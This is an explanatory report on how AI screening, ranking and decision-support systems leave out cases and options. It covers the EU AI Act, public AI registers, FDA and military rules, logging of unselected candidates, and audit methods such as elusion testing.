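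The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is better suited to such cases. It classes some uses as high-risk, including filtering job applications, assessing eligibility for public benefits, setting priorities for emergency services and triaging emergency patients. Developers can claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, but not if the system profiles people, so ranking applicants remains high-risk. The Act's preamble suggests that software that spots duplicate applications could be exempt. Such software can also remove someone by mistake, as the office's rule about second reports from the same address might.

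Deployers of high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are using such a system. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by a decision also has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, so an employer could argue that it made no decision about an applicant whose file it never opened. The SCHUFA judgment supports the opposite view, because an employer that always stops at rank 50 relies completely on the ranking. But that judgment interpreted the GDPR, which is worded differently from Article 86.

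Anyone can learn from a public register that a system exists. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are tools for government employees, so members of the public encounter them only through what officials do or fail to do. The entries describe technical features and expected time savings at some length, but rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, how often it is wrong or how much discretion an official keeps.

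These gaps are serious for systems that direct officials' attention. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool uses 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches and flag travellers as security risks. The register contains almost nothing on how officers review the results, so readers cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or a compulsory check. Another entry describes a model that finds unemployment insurance cases where recalculation would make no difference. If staff skip those cases, a claimant wrongly included among them could lose money, and the published description does not show how anyone would notice the error.

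Systems can also be missing from the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. Chinook, which the immigration department has used to process applications for visas and study permits, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues could not establish whether officials had excluded it or described it differently. Because they studied the register rather than the systems, their evidence is strong on what the register contains but cannot show how border officers behave. They also sorted the entries by interpretation, without measuring how consistently different coders would have done so.

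The US government also publishes an inventory, which lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Caputo wants American law to also require agencies to keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and successive versions, and to follow a formal procedure before any update that in effect amends the rule the system applies. If this proposal applied to the office, a new prediction target would be a strong candidate for the procedure, because it would change which people in danger get help, while a register entry that described the model as "prioritising reports" would stay the same.

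### Whether a system must show alternatives

No general rule requires an AI system to list every reasonable option. American medical law comes close, because it makes software that offers several options easier to sell. The FDA regulates medical devices, but under a 2016 law some decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a device. To be exempt, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and must not analyse medical images. A developer whose product meets all the conditions can sell it without asking the FDA.

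In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a list of options, even a ranked one, could qualify for exemption from regulation as a medical device, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment could not. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, was also excluded from the exemption. The agency was concerned about automation bias, which it thought was more likely when people see a single answer than when they see a list.

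Developers could object that the 2016 law does not specify how many options a system must show. The distinction between a single recommendation and a list also gave them a reason to add poor options to avoid regulation, which would have produced the false choice that Faas and colleagues describe. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

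The revision is sensible where only one treatment is appropriate, but the developer must first judge whether that is the case. For many men with early prostate cancer, surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring are all reasonable. A system that recommended only surgery would fall outside the FDA's concession. One that listed surgery and radiotherapy could qualify under either version of the guidance, even though it left out monitoring, which avoids immediate treatment. A developer that prefers to offer a single answer can also apply for clearance as a device. The guidance therefore encourages developers to show more than one option but does not require them to include any particular one.

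British law places a stronger duty on the doctor. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court clarified the limits of this duty. Suppose there are ten possible treatments and a doctor judges only four to be reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement, the doctor must discuss the four and may leave out the other six.

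The Court's example assumes that the doctor has considered all ten. If software shows the doctor three and the doctor never thinks of the fourth, the patient loses a reasonable alternative that no one has judged unsuitable. The patient could argue that the doctor failed in the duty to discuss it, because that duty covers reasonable treatments whether or not the software shows them. This is the clearest legal protection for an option that a system never showed, but it helps only if the patient later learns of the treatment and can prove that not being offered it caused harm.

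### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

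The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act deal mainly with what the system puts forward. A recruiter can override a recommendation to interview someone, but cannot reconsider an applicant whose name never appears. The duty to understand a system's limits is more useful here, because a recruiter can hardly understand a filter's limits without knowing roughly how many good applicants it misses. A regulator could reasonably read Article 14 as requiring the developer to supply that figure, and the Act does require developers to state how accurate their systems are. But it does not expressly require anyone to review a sample of the cases the system did not select, and an accuracy figure from the developer's tests may not hold for a particular employer's applicants.

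The duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU governments and the Parliament agreed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

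A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. An employer could therefore keep using an old screening tool for years. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so rejected applicants may have trouble relying on it before December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR for an explanation.

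### Military systems that rank courses of action

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders a ranked list of courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected such software because they assume it leaves human judgement intact.

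The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing possible targets to an operator and prioritising targets that the operator has selected, but it covers them only as functions of a weapon system. A separate program at headquarters that ranks 200 possible targets before anyone chooses a weapon would not fall under the directive merely because its list leads to an attack.

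UN talks on these technologies have also been limited, dealing only with lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, as Dorsey notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025). The definition under discussion in November 2024 covered systems that can identify or select a target and also engage it without human intervention. It does not cover software that proposes a target and leaves the attack to a person. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reports of Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza. They argue that these systems have become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could reduce or exclude human involvement in decisions that the law assigns to people.

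Commanders must obey the law of armed conflict whatever software they use. They must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to take feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts that precautions and proportionality bind its forces.

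A commander can comply with these duties only by comparing options, and a system may already have removed the safest one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who learns that a target is about to move and asks for new options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a revised estimate of civilian harm, which the commander weighs against the risk of losing the target. An aircraft ten minutes away with a smaller bomb would not appear on the list, because the analyst's request excluded it. The analyst chose this filter and could ask again, but if a system applied it by default, the commander would have no reason to ask for other options.

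Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to these systems. The department would name one person as accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations, carry out legal reviews of the software, and keep human-readable logs. Operators would have to examine every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They would then catch a civilian building that the system had wrongly listed, but not a safer target or course of action that it had dropped, because they would review only what the system generated. To cover omissions as well, the directive would need to require operators to ask what other courses of action were feasible and why the system had left them out.

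## What a record of omitted and low-ranked options must contain

Nobody can tell a commander why a system left out a safer course of action without a record of the options it dropped. Many logs keep only what appeared on the screen and what the user did next. In the office with 10,000 reports, such a log would cover only the 500 that staff investigated. The neighbour's report about the elderly woman might survive in an archive, marked "closed", but her family could not learn from it whether a filter removed the report, the model gave it a low score, or staff ran out of time.

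### The report at rank 501

The office needs an entry for every report in the candidate set, including the 9,500 that nobody opened. The table gives a sample entry for the report at rank 501, the first to miss the cut-off. For simplicity, the example uses a single list of the year's reports that the office drew up on 2 January.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set and source | 10,000 reports from the telephone line and the web form, but none from the police | Which cases could the system have put forward? |
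| Filters | Anonymous: no. Duplicate: no | Did a fixed rule remove the report? |
| Model version and target | Version 3.2, which predicts whether investigators will confirm a report. The manager approved this target in October | What did the score measure, and who agreed to that? |
| Score and rank | 0.411, rank 501 | How close did the report come to selection? |
| Cut-off | Rank 500 (score 0.412). The head of casework chose it to match staff numbers | Who drew the line, and why there? |
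| Chance of selection | 0 | Could luck have brought the report to a caseworker? |
| On the screen | No. The screen gave only a count of unselected reports | Could a caseworker have noticed it? |
| Opened | No | Did anyone read it? |
| Override | None | Did a person change the system's result? |
| Waiting time | Arrived 9 December, closed unread 2 January (24 days) | How long did the case wait, and how did the wait end? |
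| Later outcome | Unknown. A second report about the same address arrived on 20 February | Was the person in danger? |

The candidate set, model version and cut-off are the same for every report, so the office can store them once for the whole list.

An investigator reading this entry would see that the report missed selection by a thousandth of a point, and that one more place would have been enough. The elderly woman's report, at rank 3,000, would score far below the cut-off. More staff would not have reached it, so the investigator would look at the target next. The record shows who approved the target, though it can't prove that the target was wrong.

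Some fields should record more than a yes or no. If the duplicate rule removes a report, for example, the entry should identify the earlier report it supposedly repeats, so that a reviewer can compare the two. Callers who hang up before leaving any details will have no entry, but the telephone system can count them, and the description of the candidate set should include that count.

The outcome field must allow "unknown" and accept later additions, so that no one counts a blank as a correct exclusion. The second report in February doesn't prove that anyone was in danger, but it gives the office a reason to investigate.

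In a radiology department, where the software changes only the order of the scans, waiting time matters most. A hospital that records whether the software flagged each scan and when a radiologist opened it can calculate how long unflagged patients waited. The published LungIMPACT results do not show these waiting times.

### What override rates leave out

Organisations often monitor human oversight through the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that users reject. Suppose caseworkers reject 25 of the 500 selected reports as plainly harmless and use the time to open five that the model did not select. The override rate is 5% for selected reports and about 0.05% (five in 9,500) for unselected ones. A manager who saw only the 5% would learn nothing about the reports the system left out.

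A low rate is hard to interpret because staff may agree with the system or may have stopped checking it. The 0.05% mostly reflects a lack of time.

The results of overrides are more informative than their number. If three of the five reports that caseworkers pulled up turned out to be serious, compared with about one in 95 unselected reports overall, the caseworkers evidently noticed something the model missed. The office would have good reason to reserve more places for their choices. A sudden change in overrides is also worth investigating, especially if it follows an update to the model.

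### Why engineers record the chance that an item appears

The "chance of selection" field comes from recommender systems, where engineers often record the probability that the system would show each item. Users can respond only to what they see, so a film that rarely appears gets few views and would look unpopular in a log of views alone. Many recommenders include some randomness, so an item with a middling score appears only some of the time. If engineers know how likely each item was to appear, they can correct for differences in how often items were shown.

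The correction, called *inverse-probability weighting*, divides each observed outcome by the probability of observing it. An item with a 5% chance of appearing counts 20 times when it appears, to represent similar items that did not appear.

Suppose the office always investigates the top 450 reports and fills its other 50 places by a random draw from the next 1,000. Each of those 1,000 reports has a 5% chance of selection. Staff find 280 serious reports in the top 450 and four among the 50 drawn at random. A plain count gives 284. The weighted estimate of the number of serious reports in the top 1,450 is

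280 / 1 + 4 / 0.05 = 280 + 80 = 360

If *pᵢ* is the probability of selecting report *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the report is serious and 0 when it is not, the estimated number of serious reports is the sum of *yᵢ* / *pᵢ* over the reports that staff investigated. A serious report adds 1/*pᵢ* to the total with probability *pᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1, however low its chance of selection was.

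Before putting a new model to use, the office can use the same weights to estimate how it would have performed. If the new model would have picked 200 of those 1,000 lower-ranked reports, staff will have investigated about ten of the 200 by chance, and each of the ten counts as 20 reports in the estimate.

Small selection probabilities make the estimate unstable. If staff had found three or five serious reports in the random draw instead of four, the estimate would have been 340 or 380. A probability of zero is worse, because weighting cannot account for reports that could never have been selected. The calculation covers no reports below rank 1,450, and with the office's original fixed cut-off it would cover none below rank 500.

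The system has to store each report's probability of being displayed when it makes the selection, because that probability depends on the model version and the other reports in the list, both of which may have changed by the time anyone asks. The record also needs the report's position, because the probability covers only display. A report at the bottom of a long page may have had a 100% chance of appearing there but very little chance of being noticed.

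### When a language model writes the options

If the office asks a language model to suggest care arrangements for the elderly man, it can record the full request, the model's version and settings, any documents a search supplied, and the complete answer. If the answer omits help at home, a reviewer can then check whether the documents mentioned it. If they did, the model left it out; otherwise, the search may have missed it.

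The office can't record the options that the model rejected, because the model never lists them. Some models write out their reasoning first, and that text may mention an option that the final answer drops, but it is not a reliable account. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer.

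A developer can sometimes record the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. These probabilities apply to wordings, not options. "Help at home", "a visiting carer" and "domiciliary care" may all describe the same arrangement, in which case the model divides that option's probability among them.

Repeating the request, as Malthouse and colleagues did with brands, gives a rough substitute. The office could send it 40 times and record the share of answers that include help at home. If none do, the true share could still be up to about 7%, because an option with a 7% chance of appearing would be missing from all 40 answers about one time in 20. Someone must also think of help at home before they can count how often it appears.

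### A clinical agent that scores every option

The office could instead give a model a fixed list of options and record a probability for each one. Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, an experimental system for emergency and intensive care, this way. It chooses tests, makes a diagnosis and selects treatment without writing any decisions as free text. At each step, a model receives a question with set answers and returns a probability for every answer. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to these probabilities, such as carrying out the most probable action or ordering a test when the probability that it is needed reaches 0.5. The log keeps the question, the patient data used, all the probabilities and the rule.

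One patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the agent gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder was gone, and 0.05 to a pulmonary embolism, which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A log of final answers would contain only the embolism diagnosis, but this log also records its low initial probability and how much each scan raised it.

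Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It made the right diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. A conventional agent that works in text scored 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7% with three different language models, so scoring every option reduced accuracy somewhat compared with the best of them. But Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient, compared with more than 90 for the conventional agent, and running all 546 cases cost $1.31, compared with $20.50 to $79.70.

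The agent's confidence in 269 of its diagnoses was high enough that it did not send them to a clinician, and four of these were wrong. The log showed that in all four cases a single imaging report had sharply raised the agent's confidence. When the researchers removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four were correct.

The fourth patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, which the agent misdiagnosed as an inflamed gallbladder. It had not ordered the blood tests for pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the patient's actual result, the diagnosis stayed the same, but the agent's confidence fell low enough for it to refer the case to a clinician. An ordinary log has no entry for a test that nobody ordered, but here a reviewer can look up the probability the agent assigned to the patient needing that test, or the group of tests it belongs to.

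The researchers found the four errors by comparing the agent's answers with the diagnoses in the hospital's records, not from the log alone, so a hospital using such a system would still need the outcome field. Those records are also debatable. One of the four patients had been scanned the day after gallbladder surgery. The agent diagnosed the bleeding described in the scan report, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

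A more basic limit is that the agent's running list of possible diagnoses offered only the 12 diseases in the test and "other", so a thirteenth disease could appear only as "other". Bao and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose the options and the decision model could score them. This would allow more options, but the log would still omit any that the language model never proposed. No one has tested whether doctors on a ward would use such a log, because the study used only past records.

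### Updates that nobody announced

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model produced it, and developers change their models often. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for the problem that arises when the same input starts to give a different output and users can't tell why.

The paper's hypothetical example is a system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months of use, the hospitals' scanners receive new software, and the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer.

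Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

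The update may not have caused this patient's injury, since in the example it made transfers more common among the elderly. A complete record would include the patient's data, kept by the hospital, and the old model, kept by the developer. Running the old model on that data would show whether it would have recommended a transfer.

Announcing every update would swamp users with trivial notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The developer keeps a set of measurements of the system, *m*, and compares their values after each update with those at installation:

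disclose the update if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > *ε*

Here *t*₀ is the date of installation, *tᵢ* is the date of the update, Δ is a measure of the difference, such as the sum of the changes, and *ε* is the largest difference that can go unannounced. Doctors would see a short banner naming the patients for whom recommendations may differ, and auditors would get a detailed log. If an update fell below the threshold *ε*, the developer would be responsible for having judged it unimportant.

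What the rule catches depends largely on what the developer measures. Suppose 100 of the office's 400 serious reports concern older people. The old model finds 70 of these and 230 of the others. A new version finds 55 and 245. Overall recall is 75% both times, so a developer who measured only that would record no change. Measured separately, recall falls by 15 percentage points for older people and rises by 5 for everyone else. The sizes of these changes add up to 20 points, which would exceed a threshold of 10.

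The rule is also weak because it compares each update with the system as first installed. If a third version restored the original behaviour, the rule would require no notice, even though staff had grown used to the second version. Comparing each update with the last version users knew about, as well as with the first, would avoid this.

For a ranking system, it would also help to run both versions on the same list and count the cases that cross the cut-off. Two models can find the same number of serious reports while selecting quite different people. Agencies that kept the dossier of versions and tests Caputo proposes would have most of the material for this comparison.

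### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the developer monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act leaves the contents of the logs largely open. Developers have to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and their own assessment of its risks, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide for engineers.

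The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that searches for faces in a database. The log must cover when each use started and ended, the database searched, the people who checked the results, and "the input data for which the search has led to a match". The database entry shows where the candidates came from. But the Act does not require the log to include input data from searches that found no match, so a person whom the system failed to recognise need not appear in it.

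For other high-risk systems, Article 12 can reasonably be read as already covering unselected cases. The main risk of a tool that sorts emergency calls is that it will rank a dangerous one too low, and nobody can identify that risk from a log of the calls ranked high. But the article refers only to "events", and a developer could argue that a low score is normal operation and needs no entry. The article's wording does not settle the question.

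Technical standards could settle in practice what the record must contain, because a developer that follows a standard adopted for the Act can normally presume that it complies. Two are in preparation. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on events that help to analyse hazards, reveal substantial modifications, or support monitoring by the developer and deployer. It builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither was final.

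The international draft concentrates on malfunctions. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, logs must contain error codes, the severity of each error, failed operations and attempts to recover, along with the time and the component involved. Routine activity can also trigger an entry, but the draft prescribes no fixed format. Nothing malfunctioned when the office's model ranked the elderly woman's report 3,000th, so a log could include every item in VDE's summary and still omit her report. The drafters could fix this by requiring developers of filtering or ranking systems to log the candidate set, the cut-off and each case's score.

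According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Developers have the same duty under Article 19, according to the online copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but did not change any of these articles, as the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* show.

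Six months can be too short to discover an omission. The LungIMPACT cancer patients whom both the software and the staff missed waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted nearly half of these patients' entries before they were diagnosed. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could insist on longer where omissions take longer to discover.

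### Cost, privacy and unread logs

Storage would cost the office almost nothing. At two kilobytes an entry, 10,000 reports a year would take up 20 megabytes. A shopping platform that scores hundreds of videos for every request has a harder task, but it could record every candidate for a random sample of requests. Taobao's store of unseen videos shows that even a very large platform can keep some of what it leaves out. Keeping old models working and finding out what happened to people later would cost far more than storing the entries.

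Privacy is a stronger objection. The office would hold information about thousands of people it never investigated, including accusations that may be false. The neighbour's report casts suspicion on the woman's son, who might be looking after her well. Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The office could delete the text of closed reports after a year and keep only the scores, ranks and dates, without names. But then it could not rescore the old reports if it discovered that its target was wrong, or find the people it had failed. A compromise is to store the text separately, allow access only for audits and repairs, and record who opens it.

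Checking whether a system leaves out particular groups may require more personal data, such as applicants' ages, which were missing from the data in the Workday case. The Digital Omnibus on AI makes some of these checks easier in the EU by extending to deployers the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Staff may also object to a record of everything they open. Caseworkers who expect managers to judge them by the log might click on reports just to have it recorded, and the "opened" field would no longer be evidence that anyone had read the report. The office could limit this by using the field to study the system rather than to rank its employees.

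A complete log is of little use if nobody examines it. Caputo describes how accountability requirements slow American agencies down and lead them to produce defensive paperwork. To change a single number in an air pollution standard, officials spent three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could greatly reduce the effort of examining such records. That is more plausible for a structured log than for a stack of documents, because the log has an entry for each omitted report, and an ordinary program can find and count those entries.

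Ferrario and Hatherley want users to acknowledge notices about updates, so that an organisation can prove they received them. But a doctor in a hurry may acknowledge a banner without taking it in, and the click would protect the hospital more than the patient. The office would do better to give one manager a short monthly summary and the authority to act on it. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 reports concerned isolated older people. If the model ranked them no differently from the rest, about 15 would reach the top 500. If only two did, the manager could see this from the counts in the summary, without opening any reports, and ask why.

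## How audits measure what was missed

An auditor cannot tell from counts in a log how many of the unselected reports described a real danger, because staff investigate only the reports that the model ranks highest. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions leave the true outcomes of some cases unknown.

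*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant before trial and so never learns whether that person would have come to court if released. Similarly, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only in cases they chose to investigate. This problem sometimes doesn't arise in medicine. Hospitals diagnosed sepsis in many patients whom Epic's model never flagged, so the Michigan researchers could count the 1,709 it missed.

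Selective labels can make a failing system look accurate. Suppose the office tests its model each year on the reports that staff investigated. If every report about an isolated older person ranks too low to be investigated, the test includes none of these reports and finds no misses among them.

Retraining on the same reports can make the blind spot permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which each person's score is one recorded feature multiplied by a single weight, and the decision-maker accepts anyone who scores zero or more. If the weight is positive, the decision-maker accepts only people with one value of the feature, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on data from those people pushes the weight to its maximum, regardless of how the rejected people would have turned out.

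The office might try to correct for the missing outcomes, for example by giving extra weight to investigated reports that resemble closed ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. Records are frequently less complete than that. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may know things about a defendant that an algorithm never received. If judges release people partly because a reliable relative is in court, the good behaviour of those people is weak evidence about detained defendants with similar files.

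*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that selected cases alone can never set a useful upper limit on what a system missed. For example, two offices could have the same model and the same 500 investigated reports, but none of the 9,500 closed reports is serious in the first office and all of them are in the second. A reliable limit for the second office must be 9,500. The first office has the same evidence, so it cannot justify a lower limit without examining some closed reports.

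### The elusion test

American lawyers have a routine way to measure what a document search missed. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company with hundreds of thousands of emails usually searches them with keywords or with *technology-assisted review* (TAR), software that learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. A lawyer who signs the response certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, so they need some evidence that the search did not miss too much.

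An *elusion test* can supply that evidence. Favro sets out the procedure in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent dispute. The lawyers read a random sample of the *null set*, which contains every document that their search terms did not match or that they read and judged irrelevant. They hand over anything relevant, and both sides then discuss whether to search further. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which a court found such a test reasonable and proportionate even though the two sides had agreed on the search terms.

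The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. If the null set contains *U* documents and the lawyers find *k* relevant ones in a sample of *n*, then

estimated misses = *U* × *k* / *n*

If the original search found *T* relevant documents, then

estimated recall = *T* / (*T* + *U* × *k* / *n*)

The same formulas apply to the office. Under its lower standard of seriousness, staff find 350 of the 800 reports that need action. To estimate how many they miss, the manager orders a check of a random sample of the 9,500 closed reports.

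| | Check 100 reports | Check 600 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the sample that needed action | 5 | 28 |
| Elusion rate | 5% | 4.7% |
| Estimated misses | 475 | 443 |
| 95% range for misses | about 205 to 1,060 | about 310 to 630 |
| Estimated recall | 42% | 44% |
| 95% range for recall | 25% to 63% | 36% to 53% |

Both estimates are close to the true figure of 450. The ranges come from the Wilson method, a common approximation whose ranges include the true number in about 95 of every 100 samples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prefer exact calculations, whose ranges include the true number at least as often as stated. For the smaller sample, an exact two-sided range would be about 155 to 1,070.

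An elusion rate of 5% in the smaller check implies that the office probably misses more people than it finds, even though the rate sounds low. The check also gives the manager an estimate of the total number of people in need, which is required to separate the shortage of staff from the ranking error. But the manager could not tell from this check whether the office finds a quarter of the people in need or more than half.

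Checking 600 reports narrows the range by almost two thirds, but the office can investigate only 500 reports a year. Even 100 checks would use a fifth of that capacity. Ordinary investigations find a report that needs action 70% of the time, compared with 5% in the sample, so 100 checks could leave up to 65 people without help that year. Fewer people would go without help if the checks replaced only the lowest-ranked of the 500 reports the office would otherwise investigate.

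The office could instead check 100 reports a year for six years, as long as the model and the mix of reports stay much the same. It could also begin each check with a telephone call. Calls are cheaper but will miss some dangers, and the ranges in the table hold only if every check gives the right answer.

Showing that very little was missed takes far more work than showing that a lot was. To be 95% sure of having missed fewer than 100 reports, the office would need to check about 280 and find no missed reports among them. To be equally sure of having missed fewer than ten, it would need to check about 2,460. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that the required number grows this way for any valid audit, including one that chooses each report based on the result of the last. The office might find missed reports faster by looking just below the cut-off, but it would then rely on the scores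 it wanted to test.

A sample of 100 is also too small to reveal much about a particular group. It would contain only about three of the 298 closed reports about isolated older people. A manager worried about that group should draw a separate sample from those 298. Neither sample would include callers who hung up before anyone logged a report.

### Disputes over elusion tests

One dispute is about what a low elusion rate proves. In the patent case, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of its 590,706 unproduced documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. That is far below 2%, which Favro, whom the court had appointed to deal with the parties' disputes, gives as an example of a benchmark the parties might agree on. But it still implies that about 490 relevant documents were left unproduced, nine times the 54 that the company had just produced from the searches in question. Because the sample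 contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 135 to 1,790.

Favro warned that a low elusion rate can be misleading when the null set is large and relevant documents are rare. One additional search had already found 28 documents, all relevant. He ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents from a further search, partly because of concerns about its elusion test.

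A low elusion rate could mislead the office in the same way. Under its stricter standard, the office misses 100 of 400 serious reports, yet its elusion rate is only about 1%. If only 150 of the 10,000 reports were serious, even an office that picked its 500 at random would have an elusion rate of 1.5% and pass a 2% benchmark.

Deal Genius's sample size was probably deliberate. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among e-discovery practitioners. A two-point margin is useless when the rate is a fraction of a point. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a polemic against bad statistics in document review, criticizes such margins for making estimates of recall look several times more precise than they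 are.

Some practitioners think a wide range is good enough. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a review that found 4,000 relevant documents and probably missed between 60 and 810, for a recall of 83% to 99%. The article considers this more than adequate to defend the review in court. That seems right when even the bottom of the range is acceptable. The office's range for recall, from 25% to 63%, would show only that the model misses many people.

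A second dispute is about where the recall calculation should start. Suppose keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software found. Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors of reporting only the software's recall, which in this example is 80%.

They also object to reviewers knowing how a document was previously classified, because this can influence the reviewers' judgement. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. The office would have the same problem if its caseworkers knew that a report came from the closed pile, since they might expect to find nothing.

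Grossman used a stricter procedure as the court's appointee in a lawsuit over chicken prices. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* explains that the sample combined 500 documents reviewers had judged relevant, 500 they had judged irrelevant and 2,000 nobody had reviewed. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. For each group, an auditor multiplies the share of sampled documents that the expert judged relevant by the group's total size. Estimated recall is the first group's result divided by the sum of all three. This method also corrects for documents that the reviewers had wrongly judged relevant. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, similarly recommends sampling all documents instead of only the unreviewed ones.

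Timing can also bias the result. Review teams often estimate recall after each batch and stop the first time the estimate reaches their target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this rule stops too early on average. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant and the lawyers want to find half of them. They mark ten documents at random in advance and stop once they have found five of them. On average, they will have found only about 45% of the collection, because the search ends early whenever the marked documents happen to turn up early. The paper proposes a rule that sometimes waits for one more marked document, and a stricter one that guarantees the target with a chosen level of confidence.

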